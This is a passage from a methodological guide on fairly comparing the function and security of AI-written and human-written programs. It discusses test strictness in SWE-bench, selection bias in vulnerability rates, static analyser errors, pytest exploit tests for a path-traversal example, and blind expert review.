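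A matched comparison takes less work to update than to create, because the human programs, specifications and tests stay the same and the researcher only has to generate new AI programs and repeat the measurements. However, publishing the human programs may put them into the training data of future models. Researchers can check for this by keeping some tasks private for later rounds and comparing results on the public and private tasks. If a new model does much better on the public ones, contamination is a likely reason.

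## Testing whether the programs work

Researchers have to establish which programs work before they compare security or quality, since an empty program can look both secure and easy to read. Many studies measure security and quality only on programs that passed the functional tests, so errors in those tests also affect the security and quality results.

A functional test runs the program on an input and checks the result against an exact answer or a required property. A random password generator, one of the exercises on Egli and Balebako's list, has no single right output, so a test can only check properties such as the length and the allowed characters. Researchers can write tests from the specification, record the human-written program's outputs and require every other program to match them, or reuse tests that came with the human-written program. The last two options save work, but the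 human-written program then passes automatically, and its incidental choices become requirements for the AI-written programs.

### Tests for `read_upload`

The specification of `read_upload` asks for the contents of a file, allows subfolders in the name and requires `FileNotFoundError` if there is no such file. These tests use the Python tool pytest, and the function `folder` creates fresh test files before each one:

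```python
import pytest
from solution import read_upload

@pytest.fixture
def folder(tmp_path):
    (tmp_path / "2026").mkdir()
    (tmp_path / "report.pdf").write_bytes(b"old report")
    (tmp_path / "2026/report.pdf").write_bytes(b"new report \xff")
    return str(tmp_path)

def test_file(folder):
    assert read_upload(folder, "report.pdf") == b"old report"

def test_subfolder(folder):
    assert read_upload(folder, "2026/report.pdf") == b"new report \xff"

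def test_missing(folder):
    with pytest.raises(FileNotFoundError):
        read_upload(folder, "missing.pdf")

def test_missing_message(folder):  # too strict
    with pytest.raises(FileNotFoundError, match="No such file"):
        read_upload(folder, "missing.pdf")
```

Each of the first three tests follows from a sentence in the specification, but small details determine how many bugs they catch. Body B, which keeps only the part of the name after the last slash, returns the old report when the test requests the new one. The test catches this only because the two files have different contents. The tests include the byte `\xff` because a program that wrongly reads the file as text will normally crash on it.

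The fourth test checks the wording of the error message, which the specification does not mention. A researcher could easily write it by running body A on a missing file and copying the message, which comes from Python and the operating system. It rejects this correct program:

```python
# D: check the location and the file, then raise an error with its own wording
base = Path(base_dir).resolve()
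path = (base / name).resolve()
if not path.is_relative_to(base) or not path.is_file():
    raise FileNotFoundError(f"no upload called {name}")
return path.read_bytes()
```

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File in the folder | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| File in a subfolder | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Missing file | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Wording of the error | pass | pass | pass | fail |

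The fourth test admits A to the security analysis and excludes D, although D resists both path traversal attacks and A resists neither. The test could therefore distort the security results too, if writers who check paths carefully also tend to write their own error messages. A and D get the same results on the other three tests. *DualGauge* (2025), which presents a benchmark for function and security together, notes that vulnerable and secure programs usually behave alike on normal inputs.

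The specification is ambiguous in some cases. If the name is `2026`, which is a folder, D raises `FileNotFoundError`, while A, B and C raise a different error on Linux. Readers may disagree about whether a folder counts as "no such file", so the researcher should clarify this in the specification or leave the case out.

Before using the tests in the comparison, the researcher can run them on several correct programs that work in different ways and several deliberately broken ones. If a correct program fails, a test is probably too strict, and if a broken one passes, a test is probably missing.

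### Tests that reject correct programs

The most closely studied tests of this kind belong to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives the project and a description of the problem, then writes a patch (a change to the existing code). The tests come from the human-written change that originally fixed the problem. Some fail before the fix and must pass after it, and others check that the rest of the project still works. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software developers screened for unfair tests.

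In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported on 138 of those tasks, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behavior missing from the description. For example, one human fix had solved three problems, but the task described only one.

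The 59.4% figure does not apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose ones that its model found hard. But even if the other 362 were flawless, the 82 flawed tasks would be 16% of the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI was confident in a lower figure, between 5% and 10%.

OpenAI then recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), and human engineers found 249 (34.1%). These counts include some tasks whose tests were too lenient.

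In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for overly strict tests in both benchmarks without human reviewers. They gave two AI models each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. A task counted as too strict only if both models answered no, which happened for 117 of the 500 Verified tasks and 258 of the 731 Pro tasks. On tasks already known to be overly strict or sound, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

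Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the strict Verified tests and reran 2,186 patches that had failed them, of which 61% now passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, since looser tests let more mistakes through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had objected to, 29% of the failed patches passed. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so its edits are not an independent check. If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the 30 best submissions would solve 33 to 60 more of the 500 tasks.

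### Tests that accept wrong programs

Tests that check too little cause the opposite error, letting wrong programs pass. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a plotting function had to handle missing data in either of two lists, x and y. The original test removed data from both lists at once, so a patch that crashed when only one had missing data still passed. Using AI-written tests, the researchers found 26 Verified tasks whose original tests were insufficient. They also found faults in the software that reads the test results. Together, the two problems had let 345 wrong patches count as correct across Verified and a smaller set called Lite.

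*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) went further by having a model write plausible but wrong patches, then tests that catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 best agents, across 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

In the first version of the new tests, those for 53 of the 500 tasks again required something specific to the human reference, and the researchers corrected them by hand. They report this as a false rejection rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) rightly separates this rate from the share of correct patches that the tests reject. One faulty test might reject a single good patch or thirty, so the 10.6% does not show how many of the 2,184 rejections were mistakes.

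A difference from the human reference is also weak evidence of an error. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied accepted patches from three tools. SWE-bench runs only some of each project's own tests, and 7.8% of the patches failed when the researchers ran all the tests. In new tests, 29.6% behaved differently from the human reference. The researchers inspected 77 of these divergent patches and judged 28.6% to be certainly wrong. Treating every difference as a mistake would have rejected many patches that may have been acceptable. They estimate that wrong patches had raised the tools' scores by about 6 percentage points.

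### Which side the tests favour

When the tests come from the human-written reference program, that program always scores 100%. Overly strict tests then lower only the AI score, and tests that check too little raise only the AI score. These two errors don't necessarily cancel out.

The research organisation METR checked the human patches' automatic 100% against maintainers' judgement in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 human patches without being told who had written each one. The projects had previously accepted all the human patches, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

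Some of those rejections were about code quality, so not every rejection means that a program failed to work. METR also warns against treating the result as a comparison of people and models under equal conditions, since each model had one attempt and developers usually revise their patches after feedback. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

METR's maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. Their sample differs from that of Aggarwal and Hu, whose results this seems to contradict. Aggarwal and Hu studied the failures of the 30 best submissions on tasks they already suspected, whereas METR's small sample came from a few agents and was not limited to suspect tasks. METR's maintainers also counted a patch as wrongly rejected only if they were willing to accept it, which requires more than that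 it works.

If the researcher recruits new programmers, they have not seen the reference either, so a strict test hurts both sides. But if the model remembers the original, the test favors the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the release notes that introduced it. A newly recruited programmer would have had to guess the name.

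Writing tests from the specification avoids most of this. Kadam cites DeepSWE, a benchmark with hand-written tests for newly written tasks. An independent AI judge disputed these tests' verdicts in 1.4% of runs, compared with 32.4% for the tests that SWE-bench Pro inherited from the original projects. A human reviewer can then read a random sample of passes and failures from both the AI-written and human-written programs, without knowing which are which. Reviewing only the AI failures would catch only AI programs that were wrongly failed, so it would raise the AI score and leave the human score unchanged.

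### Programs lost in Egli and Balebako's trial

Egli and Balebako planned 3,900 AI programs and ran 3,832 of them (98%). Of the 3,900, 2,615 (67%) gave the right answer, and the researchers measured complexity and security only on those. They lost no human programs this way because they had picked highly ranked solutions.

Their error counts add up to 1,204, which is 13 fewer than the difference between the programs they ran and those that were correct. The last column is a judgment based on their description of the failures:

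| Failure | Programs | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| No output | 426 | Mostly the setup |
| Wrong answer | 394 | Mostly the model |
| Invalid syntax | 194 | The model, or ordinary text mixed with the code |
| Waited for typed input | 70 | The setup |
| Undefined name or variable | 60 | The model |
| File or system error | 19 | Mostly the setup |
| Other crashes | 41 | Mostly the model |

The programs that produced no output had either mishandled their input, which the researchers had pasted into the same text as the exercise, or contained an answer in words instead of code. The instructions encouraged both mistakes. Advent of Code puzzles, for example, instruct human players to submit an answer rather than a program, so a model that gives only the answer has followed the instructions.

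If every program that failed in the three rows that point mainly to the setup had been correct, 3,130 of the 3,900 programs (80%) would have succeeded. That is an upper limit, because some of them would have given wrong answers anyway. Invalid syntax is harder to attribute to either the model or the setup. A missing bracket is the model's mistake, but good code with an explanation around it may fail only because the researcher's software did not separate the two.

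The losses also differed between models. GPT-4.1 was nearly always correct, so the exercises were solvable, but results from the newer GPT-5 models varied more, and some models never solved certain exercises. The setup may have suited some models better than others.

A small trial run would have exposed most of these problems. The researcher can then correct the specification and generate all the programs again, which is fairer than repairing individual replies by hand. Generating extra programs can make up for the remaining losses. At a 67% success rate, a researcher who needs 40 working programs would need to generate about 60. Extra programs don't help with tasks that a model never solves, which is where the losses can bias the security results.

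### Security among the programs that work

Researchers often judge security only on programs that pass the functional tests. This removes the empty programs but creates a selection problem.

Suppose a person and a model each write one program for the same 100 tasks. All the human programs work, and 20 are vulnerable. Of the AI programs, 60 work, and 9 of those are vulnerable. Among working programs, 15% of the model's and 20% of the person's are vulnerable, so the model seems to write safer code.

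But the model's 40 failures are probably not random. Harder tasks often involve more inputs, files and permissions, which leaves more room for security flaws. Suppose that 14 of the 20 vulnerable human programs were for tasks the model failed. Then on the 60 tasks that both solved, only 6 human programs are vulnerable, or 10%, compared with 15% of the model's. In that case, the model looked safer because its failures had removed many of the riskier tasks from its results.

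The joint pass rate, which counts all 100 tasks, is 80% for the person and 51% for the model.

| Figure | Person | Model | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, among each side's working programs | 20 of 100 (20%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | How risky is a program from this source once it has passed the tests? |
| Vulnerable, on tasks that both solved | 6 of 60 (10%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | Who leaves more flaws on the tasks that both can do? |
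| Joint pass rate | 80 of 100 (80%) | 51 of 100 (51%) | How often does a request produce a program that works and is secure? |

The first row is useful to a company that accepts AI code only if it passes the tests, but it does not compare the model and the human programmers on the same tasks. The second row does, though it excludes the 40 tasks that the model failed.

The joint pass rate counts every task, so it has no selection problem, but it mixes two kinds of failure. The person scores 29 points higher than the model. Of those points, 26 come from the 40 tasks on which the AI programs did not work, and 3 come from extra vulnerabilities on the other 60. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) recommends also reporting function and security separately, because different failures can produce the same joint score. A model with 51 working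 programs, all secure, would also score 51%, and so would one with 100 working programs of which 49 are vulnerable.

Studies that compare models often use the rate in the first row. *DeepGuard* (2026), which presents a method for making models write safer code, says this rate separates a model's security knowledge from its general ability to solve problems. The invented example shows that this separation is incomplete, because the rate still depends on which tasks the model could solve.

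Judging a method by its joint rate can change the conclusion about whether it helps. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025), Dai, Xu and Tao examined techniques for making AI code more secure. Earlier researchers had tested these techniques for function and security on different sets of tasks. Most of the techniques made the code work less often, and when Dai and colleagues checked both properties on the same programs, almost none improved the joint rate. Kadam adds that many of them cut the original model's joint performance by more than half.

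A joint rate also depends on the number of attempts. Many studies report the chance that at least one of k programs both works and is secure. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) gives the usual estimate for one task: if a model wrote n programs and s of them were working and secure, the chance is 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 4 of 10 programs work and are secure, the chance is 40% for one attempt and 1 − 6/252, about 98%, for five. The larger figure applies in practice only if someone can recognise a working, secure program among the five. If each person in the study submits one program, the fair comparison is with the model's single-attempt rate.

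## Measuring security

Researchers look for security flaws with static analysers, exploit tests and expert review, each of which misses some. A method that misses the same share of flaws in AI-written and human-written programs makes the gap between them look smaller, but one that errs more on one group can reverse the result.

### How static analysers work and how often they err

A static analyser parses source code and checks it against a list of rules. One rule might warn whenever a function joins a parameter to a path and reads the file at that path. It would flag body A of `read_upload`, which an attacker can exploit, but also body C, which checks the path first. A refined rule might accept any function that calls `resolve()`. It would pass C, but also a function that works out the full path and never checks it.

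Semgrep, the analyser that Improta and colleagues used to check security, matches patterns in the source code, so it can scan a single function without the rest of the project. CodeQL builds a database of the program and then searches it for known flaws. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), which examined C and C++ code from ten models, CodeQL could analyse only the files that compiled, and its results differed from those of another tool, Snyk Code.

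Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, measured the errors of Semgrep and CodeQL on AI-written code. They took 1,080 programs that GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks, each designed around one CWE type. One reviewer checked every program for that flaw, and a second reviewer checked 108 of them and almost always agreed. The reviewers found the flaw in 39% of the programs. The last column follows from the other figures:

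| | Share of flawed programs that the tool flagged | Share of flagged programs that were flawed | Share of secure programs that the tool flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% | about 32% |
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% | about 11% |
| Both tools together | 30% | 76% | about 6% |

Semgrep classified 60% of the programs as secure, and the reviewers classified 61%. These figures are close only because Semgrep happened to raise about as many false alarms as there were flaws it missed.

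Errors of this size can hide a large gap. Suppose that 20% of the human programs and 40% of the AI programs are flawed, and that Semgrep flags 54% of flawed programs and 32% of the rest in both groups. It would then flag about 36% of the human programs and 41% of the AI programs, so the two groups would look nearly equal even though the AI programs were flawed twice as often.

Error rates measured on tasks that invite a particular flaw do not carry over to everyday code. Semgrep flagged only a few percent of the human functions in the Naples study, so its false alarm rate there must be far below 32%. Firouzi and Ghafari also did not review any human-written programs, so their study does not show whether the tools are equally accurate on AI-written and human-written code.

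### The Naples security results

Improta and colleagues ran Semgrep on all the human functions and their AI versions. The table shows the share of functions with at least one security finding:

| | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.55% | 8.02% | 8.02% | 5.72% |
| Java | 3.00% | 8.18% | 19.56% | 6.14% |
| C | 8.90% | 9.38% | 9.11% | 6.72% |

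The summary of the Python and Java rows gives a range of 1.4 to 6.5 times as many vulnerable functions from models as from people. This range leaves out Qwen2.5-Coder in Python, whose ratio is 1.03. The lower end should therefore be 1.0, and the claim that "AI code is less secure in Python" holds for two of the three models.

The extra findings in the models' Python and Java code come from a few types of flaw. In Python, Semgrep reported command injection 13,419 times in the OpenAI model's code and 2,243 times in human code. In Java, 62% of the findings in DeepSeek-Coder's code concerned either sensitive data in log files or debugging code left in the program.

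The choice of rules also affects the size of the gap. About half of the findings in human Python code (13,157 of 25,678) are of one type, CWE-754, a missing check for unusual conditions. Semgrep rates nearly all of these as only informational. The OpenAI model's code has 1.6 times as many findings as human code with this type included and 3.1 times as many without it.

Counts alone can be hard to interpret, as with path traversal in Java, the flaw in body A. Semgrep reported it 14 times in human code, 2,886 times in ChatGPT's and 3,738 times in DeepSeek-Coder's, but only 4 times in Qwen2.5-Coder's. People may have been more careful than ChatGPT and DeepSeek-Coder. Semgrep may also have missed flaws in the human code, because a human function often receives the file name from code elsewhere in the project, whereas a self-contained program includes the code that supplies the name.

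In C, Semgrep rated more findings as errors or critical in the human code (13,565) than in the code from gpt-oss-20B (5,941), Qwen2.5-Coder (6,580) or DeepSeek-Coder (11,491). Most of the difference comes from classic buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The models' code had more findings than the human code for race conditions, in which an attacker changes something between a program's check and its next step. Two of the models also had more findings for command injection.

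The human C functions are about two to four times as long as the models', so they have more places for a finding, which matters when comparing findings per line. Semgrep assigns its severity ratings to patterns in the code, and nobody tested whether an attack on these functions would succeed.

### Whether analyser errors cancel

An analyser that misses the same share of flaws in two sets of programs understates the gap between them. If it finds half the flaws in each, a gap of ten points shrinks to five. Improta and colleagues argue that false alarms do not threaten their comparisons, because a rule's false-positive rate "applies uniformly to all four authors and cancels out". Subtracting one count from the other does remove false alarms if each set has the same number, but it doesn't correct for missed flaws.

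The analyser may also make errors at different rates on AI-written and human-written code. Improta and colleagues inspected a random selection of findings and saw no systematic false positives, but they did not estimate an error rate for each kind of code, and inspecting findings cannot reveal flaws that the analyser missed. They acknowledge a remaining risk of bias where a rule's accuracy depends on the author's style.

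Their C results contain a clear case of unequal errors. Qwen2.5-Coder returned nothing for 6.61% of the C tasks and unreadable code for 9.54%, together 16.15%. Semgrep cannot report a finding in an empty reply or in code it cannot parse, so these tasks count as free of vulnerabilities. Leaving them out for every author changes the picture:

| C functions | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
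|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty or unreadable | 4.13% | 4.59% | 13.17% | 16.15% |
| With a finding, share of all | 8.90% | 9.38% | 9.11% | 6.72% |
| With a finding, share of the rest | 9.3% | 9.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |

The last row gives the results on the assumption that no empty or unreadable function had a finding. Qwen2.5-Coder still does better than the human programmers, but the gap falls from 2.2 points to 1.3. DeepSeek-Coder, which seemed level with people, is now more than a point worse. The same correction reduces its advantage in severe findings from 15% to about 6%, while the other two models still do far better than people on that measure. Improta and colleagues themselves describe Qwen2.5-Coder's low count as partly an artifact of the missing code, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that errors cancel.

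Leaving out the failures only partly solves the problem, because the missing functions may have been the longer or harder ones. A researcher can generate those programs again, or report the results with and without them.

### Risky C functions in forum answers

*Human vs AI* (Lee, Ju and colleagues, 2026) looked more narrowly at calls to C standard library functions that are unsafe when misused, such as `strcpy`, which copies text without checking whether it fits. The study collected 113 Stack Overflow questions about C, posted after the models' training data ended, and took the first version of each accepted answer as the human program. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered every question three times, giving 339 programs per model. Three analysers then searched for unsafe uses of these functions.

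| | Human | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky calls per program | 0.50 | 2.71 | 2.39 | 1.92 |
| Share of those calls that the analysers flagged | 54% | 34% | 42% | 44% |
| Flagged calls per program | 0.27 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the models use risky functions more often but people use them more dangerously. One sentence in their evaluation says that people use them more often, which contradicts their figure and abstract. The last row, calculated from their counts, favours the human programmers because a typical AI program contains about three times as many flagged calls. Per line of code, flagged calls are about equally common in AI and human programs.

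The models also had an extra instruction to write a complete program that runs without issues, while a forum answer may contain only the few lines that solve the problem. A complete program has to read input and print results, and in C both steps use functions on the list. The human share is also uncertain because it is based on only 57 calls. The 20-point gap with GPT-5 is probably real, but the gaps of 10 to 12 points with the other two models could be due to chance.

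The list of flagged functions includes ordinary ones such as `strlen`, which measures the length of a text. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT to avoid the flagged functions, the number of programs with a flagged `strcpy` fell from nine to two. In their printed example, the model used `strncpy_s` instead, which takes the size of the destination as an extra argument. An analyser that checks only function names would accept this call even if the size were wrong.

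### Different tools on the same C++ programs

The choice of tool can determine whether AI-written or human-written programs look safer. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,223 programs written by three open models (Gemma 3 27B, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) with 1,695 accepted human solutions to 851 programming contest tasks. It used two static analysers, Cppcheck and Clang-Tidy, and two other kinds of tool.

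Sanitizers are checks that the compiler builds into a program to report illegal memory accesses or arithmetic overflows while it runs. They cover only the parts of the program that the test inputs reach. A bounded model checker (here ESBMC) translates the program into formulas and searches for any input that breaks a safety rule, following each loop for a limited number of iterations.

| Share of programs flagged | Human | The three models |
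|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck | 45.1% | 33.7% to 45.6% |
| Clang-Tidy | 59.2% | 27.7% to 33.6% |
| Sanitizers, among compiled programs | 2.6% | 8.6% to 9.8% |
| Model checker, among programs with a verdict | 60.1% | 52.2% to 64.7% |

AI-written programs do better than human-written ones under Clang-Tidy, slightly better overall under the model checker, and worse under the sanitizers. The model checker flagged 1,280 of the programs that the sanitizers could test, the sanitizers flagged 657, and only 120 were flagged by both.

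The model checker considers every possible input, perhaps including numbers larger than the contest rules allow, so it may flag a human program that relies on those rules. The sanitizers used the contest's test inputs. The contest's judges, who reject programs that crash, had already accepted the human programs, whereas nobody had filtered the AI programs. After Mahmud and colleagues adjusted for the share of tests passed and for code length, the odds of a sanitizer error were still about twice as high for AI programs. An error in a contest program isn't necessarily a security flaw, since nobody is attacking it.

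A tool can also fail mostly on the human programs. The model checker ESBMC at first could not read 89.9% of them, compared with 22.7% of Gemma's. Many contest programmers begin with a line that loads the whole C++ standard library, and ESBMC cannot process that line. It appeared in 84.1% of the human programs and in none of Gemma's. After Mahmud and colleagues replaced it and made two other harmless edits, the failure rates were 21.5% for the human programs and 22.7% for Gemma's. Comparisons should therefore report how many programs from each group each tool could read.

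### Exploit tests for `read_upload`

An exploit test avoids many false alarms because it records whether an attack works. For `read_upload`, the researcher puts a secret file outside the folder and tries to obtain it through the function:

```python
import pytest
from solution import read_upload

SECRET = b"outside the folder"

@pytest.fixture
def folder(tmp_path):
    base = tmp_path / "uploads"
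    base.mkdir()
    (tmp_path / "secret.txt").write_bytes(SECRET)
    (base / "link.txt").symlink_to(tmp_path / "secret.txt")
    return base

def leaks(folder, name):
    try:
        return read_upload(str(folder), name) == SECRET
    except Exception:
        return False

def test_parent_folder(folder):
    assert not leaks(folder, "../secret.txt")

def test_absolute_path(folder):
    assert not leaks(folder, str(folder.parent / "secret.txt"))

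def test_symbolic_link(folder):
    assert not leaks(folder, "link.txt")
```

A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, and programs that open the link normally get the other file's contents. The helper `leaks` reports success only if the function returns the secret, and it counts any error as resistance.

These three attacks still miss a common mistake. Body E works out the full path as body C does, but compares the two paths as text:

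```python
# E: accept any path that begins with the folder's path
base = Path(base_dir).resolve()
path = (base / name).resolve()
if not str(path).startswith(str(base)):
    raise FileNotFoundError(name)
return path.read_bytes()
```

If a neighbouring folder is called `uploads-old`, its path also begins with the path of `uploads`, and E will return files from it. A fourth test can put a secret there and request `../uploads-old/secret.txt`:

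| Attack | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `../secret.txt` | leaks | resists | resists | resists |
| Absolute path | leaks | resists | resists | resists |
| Symbolic link | leaks | leaks | resists | resists |
| `../uploads-old/secret.txt` | leaks | resists | resists | leaks |

Without the fourth test, E would count as secure. Even C has a weakness that none of the tests reveals. It checks the path and then opens the file, and an attacker who can replace the file with a link after the check but before the opening could still get the secret. The attack depends on timing, so a simple test would rarely manage to carry it out. Passing an exploit test therefore means only that a particular attack failed.

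The symbolic link test is fair if the specification includes a fact such as "Users can also create files and links in this folder". If untrusted users can choose only the name, somebody trusted must have put the link there, and following it may be what the owner wants. In that case, the researcher should leave the test out or report it separately.

An exploit test is biased if its author wrote it with one side's mistakes in mind. A researcher who reads the AI programs first and then adds an attack for each weakness will find more AI flaws. The attacks should come from the specification and a general list of flaws, and they should be final before anyone looks at the programs. If a program later reveals a new attack, the researcher can run it on every program.

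*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how to check security tests. Wu and colleagues started from existing tests for known vulnerabilities and found that many searched the source text, so a program could sometimes pass by including the right comments. Security experts rewrote the tests to attack the running program. Wu and colleagues accepted a set of tests only if the vulnerable version of the program passed the functional tests and failed the security test, and the repaired version passed both.

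As an added control, they pasted the lines of the repair into the vulnerable program as comments, and this program had to fail the tests. A run with no solution had to fail too. For `read_upload`, the same checks would run the tests on A, which should fail them all, on C, which should pass, and on an empty function, which should fail the functional tests.

### Exploit benchmarks without human programmers

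BaxBench has 392 tasks, which combine 28 scenarios with 14 web frameworks in six languages. Experts wrote the attacks used to test the programs, and according to Kadam, these attacks broke about half of the models' working server programs. This is strong evidence that developers should not deploy such code unchecked, but it can't show whether people would have written safer servers. Nobody has published results for programmers on the same tasks, and Mahmud and colleagues list BaxBench among the benchmarks with no human reference.

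Wu and colleagues' benchmark also lacks a human comparison group. It contains 150 vulnerabilities, 115 from public records and 35 that experts built from flaws in company code. Each vulnerability has three tasks, in which an agent writes a function, a file or a larger part of the project from a specification that never mentions security. Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The highest joint pass rate, which counts only code that is both working and secure, was 25.1%, by Claude Fable 5. The agents almost never protected the program when security depended on a policy that the specification did not state, such as who may see a record. Programmers given the same specification might not have guessed the policy either, and testing that would require a human group.

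In July 2026, the researcher Ilya Kabanov published a similar test of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that the models solved 83% to 95% of 200 tasks correctly, compared with 44% to 61% for earlier models, but only 24% to 36% of the answers were both functional and free of the flaw the task was meant to expose.

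Checkmarx, which sells application security tools, funded the work. According to Checkmarx's *The Weather Report*, Kabanov's organisation kept full control of the design, analysis and conclusions. The company's summary gives the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code, whereas Lagonsin gives it as a share of all answers. If the company's wording is right, the joint pass rate is between 20% and 34%. The broad result is the same either way.

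Kabanov used two existing benchmarks, SusVibes and CyberSecEval, which contains short code snippets. Mahmud and colleagues classify CyberSecEval as based on static analysis, while SusVibes runs security tests, so the overall range probably combines results from two kinds of measurement. SusVibes also could not provide a fair rate for human-written code because of how Zhao and colleagues chose its tasks.

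Kabanov compared models with themselves under different interventions, so the results are informative without a human group. A general instruction to follow good security practice raised the joint rate by only 1 to 8 points on the SusVibes tasks. When the models first had to list possible threats, the rate was 43% to 49%, and a separate security review afterwards brought it to 47% to 56%. The extra steps took four to five times as much computation. In several cases, a model named the correct defence in its plan and then left it out of the program. The result of a comparison with people therefore depends on whether each side has time for a review.

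### Expert review

An expert can notice flaws that no one has written a rule or an attack for, such as a page that shows one user's data to another. The best example of expert review of several programs built to the same specification predates AI-written code. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security* (2011), Finifter and Wagner examined nine versions of a web application in which members take a personality test and find people to contact. Nine professional teams had each built one version within 30 hours in a programming contest, three using Java, three Perl and three PHP.

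Finifter read all nine programs, in random order, and confirmed each suspected flaw by writing an attack. The researchers then ran Burp Suite, a tool that attacks a website from the outside without seeing its code, and checked its results by hand. They left out static analysers because they knew of none that worked equally well for all three languages, and a tool that worked better on one would have biased the comparison. A tool that analyses human code better than AI code, or the reverse, would bias a comparison of the two in the same way.

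| Flaws found | Number |
|---|---|
| By the reviewer only | 52 |
| By the tool only | 20 |
| By both | 19 |
| Total | 91 |

Every program had flaws. Two had 4 each, while the worst had 33 and no protection against cross-site scripting. This spread is another reason to collect several human programs per task.

The small overlap suggests that both methods missed many flaws. The reviewer found 19 of the 39 flaws that the tool found, or 49%. If the 71 flaws the reviewer found were also 49% of all the flaws, the total would be about 146, and both methods would have missed about 55. This estimate assumes that the two methods find flaws independently, and it is probably too high because they tended to find different kinds. Only the reviewer found flaws that affected a whole application, such as badly stored passwords.

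The reviewer also made ordinary mistakes, missing 20 flaws that the tool found. Eight resembled flaws the reviewer had spotted elsewhere in the same program, eight were in framework code the reviewer had not read, and four may have been beyond the reviewer's knowledge. The first three reviews took at least three and a half hours each and the last three under three hours. Finifter and Wagner found no sign that this change in speed affected the number of flaws found, but nine programs are too few to rule out an effect. Random order matters because if a tired or more practised reviewer reads all the AI programs last, the change in the reviewer will look like a difference between people and models.

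Reviewers should not know who wrote each program, as in the C trial by Sandoval and colleagues. Comments and layout can give the author away, so the researcher can remove the comments and run all the programs through the same formatting tool. The researcher should keep the original names in the code, since changing them could hide a flaw. At the end, each reviewer can guess who wrote each program. If the guesses are much better than chance, the review was not really blind.

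Time limits how much code experts can read, and the nine web applications alone took 26 hours. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes a common shortcut, in which scanners search all the code and people check only the warnings. The researchers scanned 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code that GPT had written for real users, and confirmed 56 flaws in 48 of them, or 2%. Checking the warnings was still the main bottleneck, partly because many of the pieces were incomplete. The 2% rate is a minimum, since nobody looked for flaws in code that the scanners had passed.

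AI models could do some of the reading. In the 48 flawed files, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each found 44 to 46 of the 56 flaws. But the models also reported several types of vulnerability in a file whose only line wrote a harmless message to a log. A model that reviews both AI-written and human-written programs might also miss flaws typical of its own code more often than those typical of human code, so its findings need to be checked against expert judgement, like those of any analyser.

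Experts are most useful in a large study for measuring the analyser's errors on each side. They review a random sample of human programs and AI programs, including ones that the analyser did not flag. Let r be the share of flawed programs that the analyser flags and f the share of secure programs that it flags by mistake. If it flags a share m of all the programs, the true share of flawed programs is:

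(m − f) / (r − f)

Suppose that the analyser flags 20% of the human programs and 25% of the AI programs, with a false alarm rate of 10% for both. In the sample, it finds only 40% of the flawed human programs, perhaps because many of their flaws involve helper functions in other files, but 70% of the flawed AI programs. The corrected rate of flawed programs is (20 − 10)/(40 − 10), or 33%, for people and (25 − 10)/(70 − 10), or 25%, for the model, so the AI programs are flawed less often even though the analyser flags them more often. Flaws are rare in everyday code, and a random sample would contain too few to estimate what share of them the analyser finds. The experts should therefore review a larger share of the flagged programs and weight the results accordingly.

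## Measuring code quality

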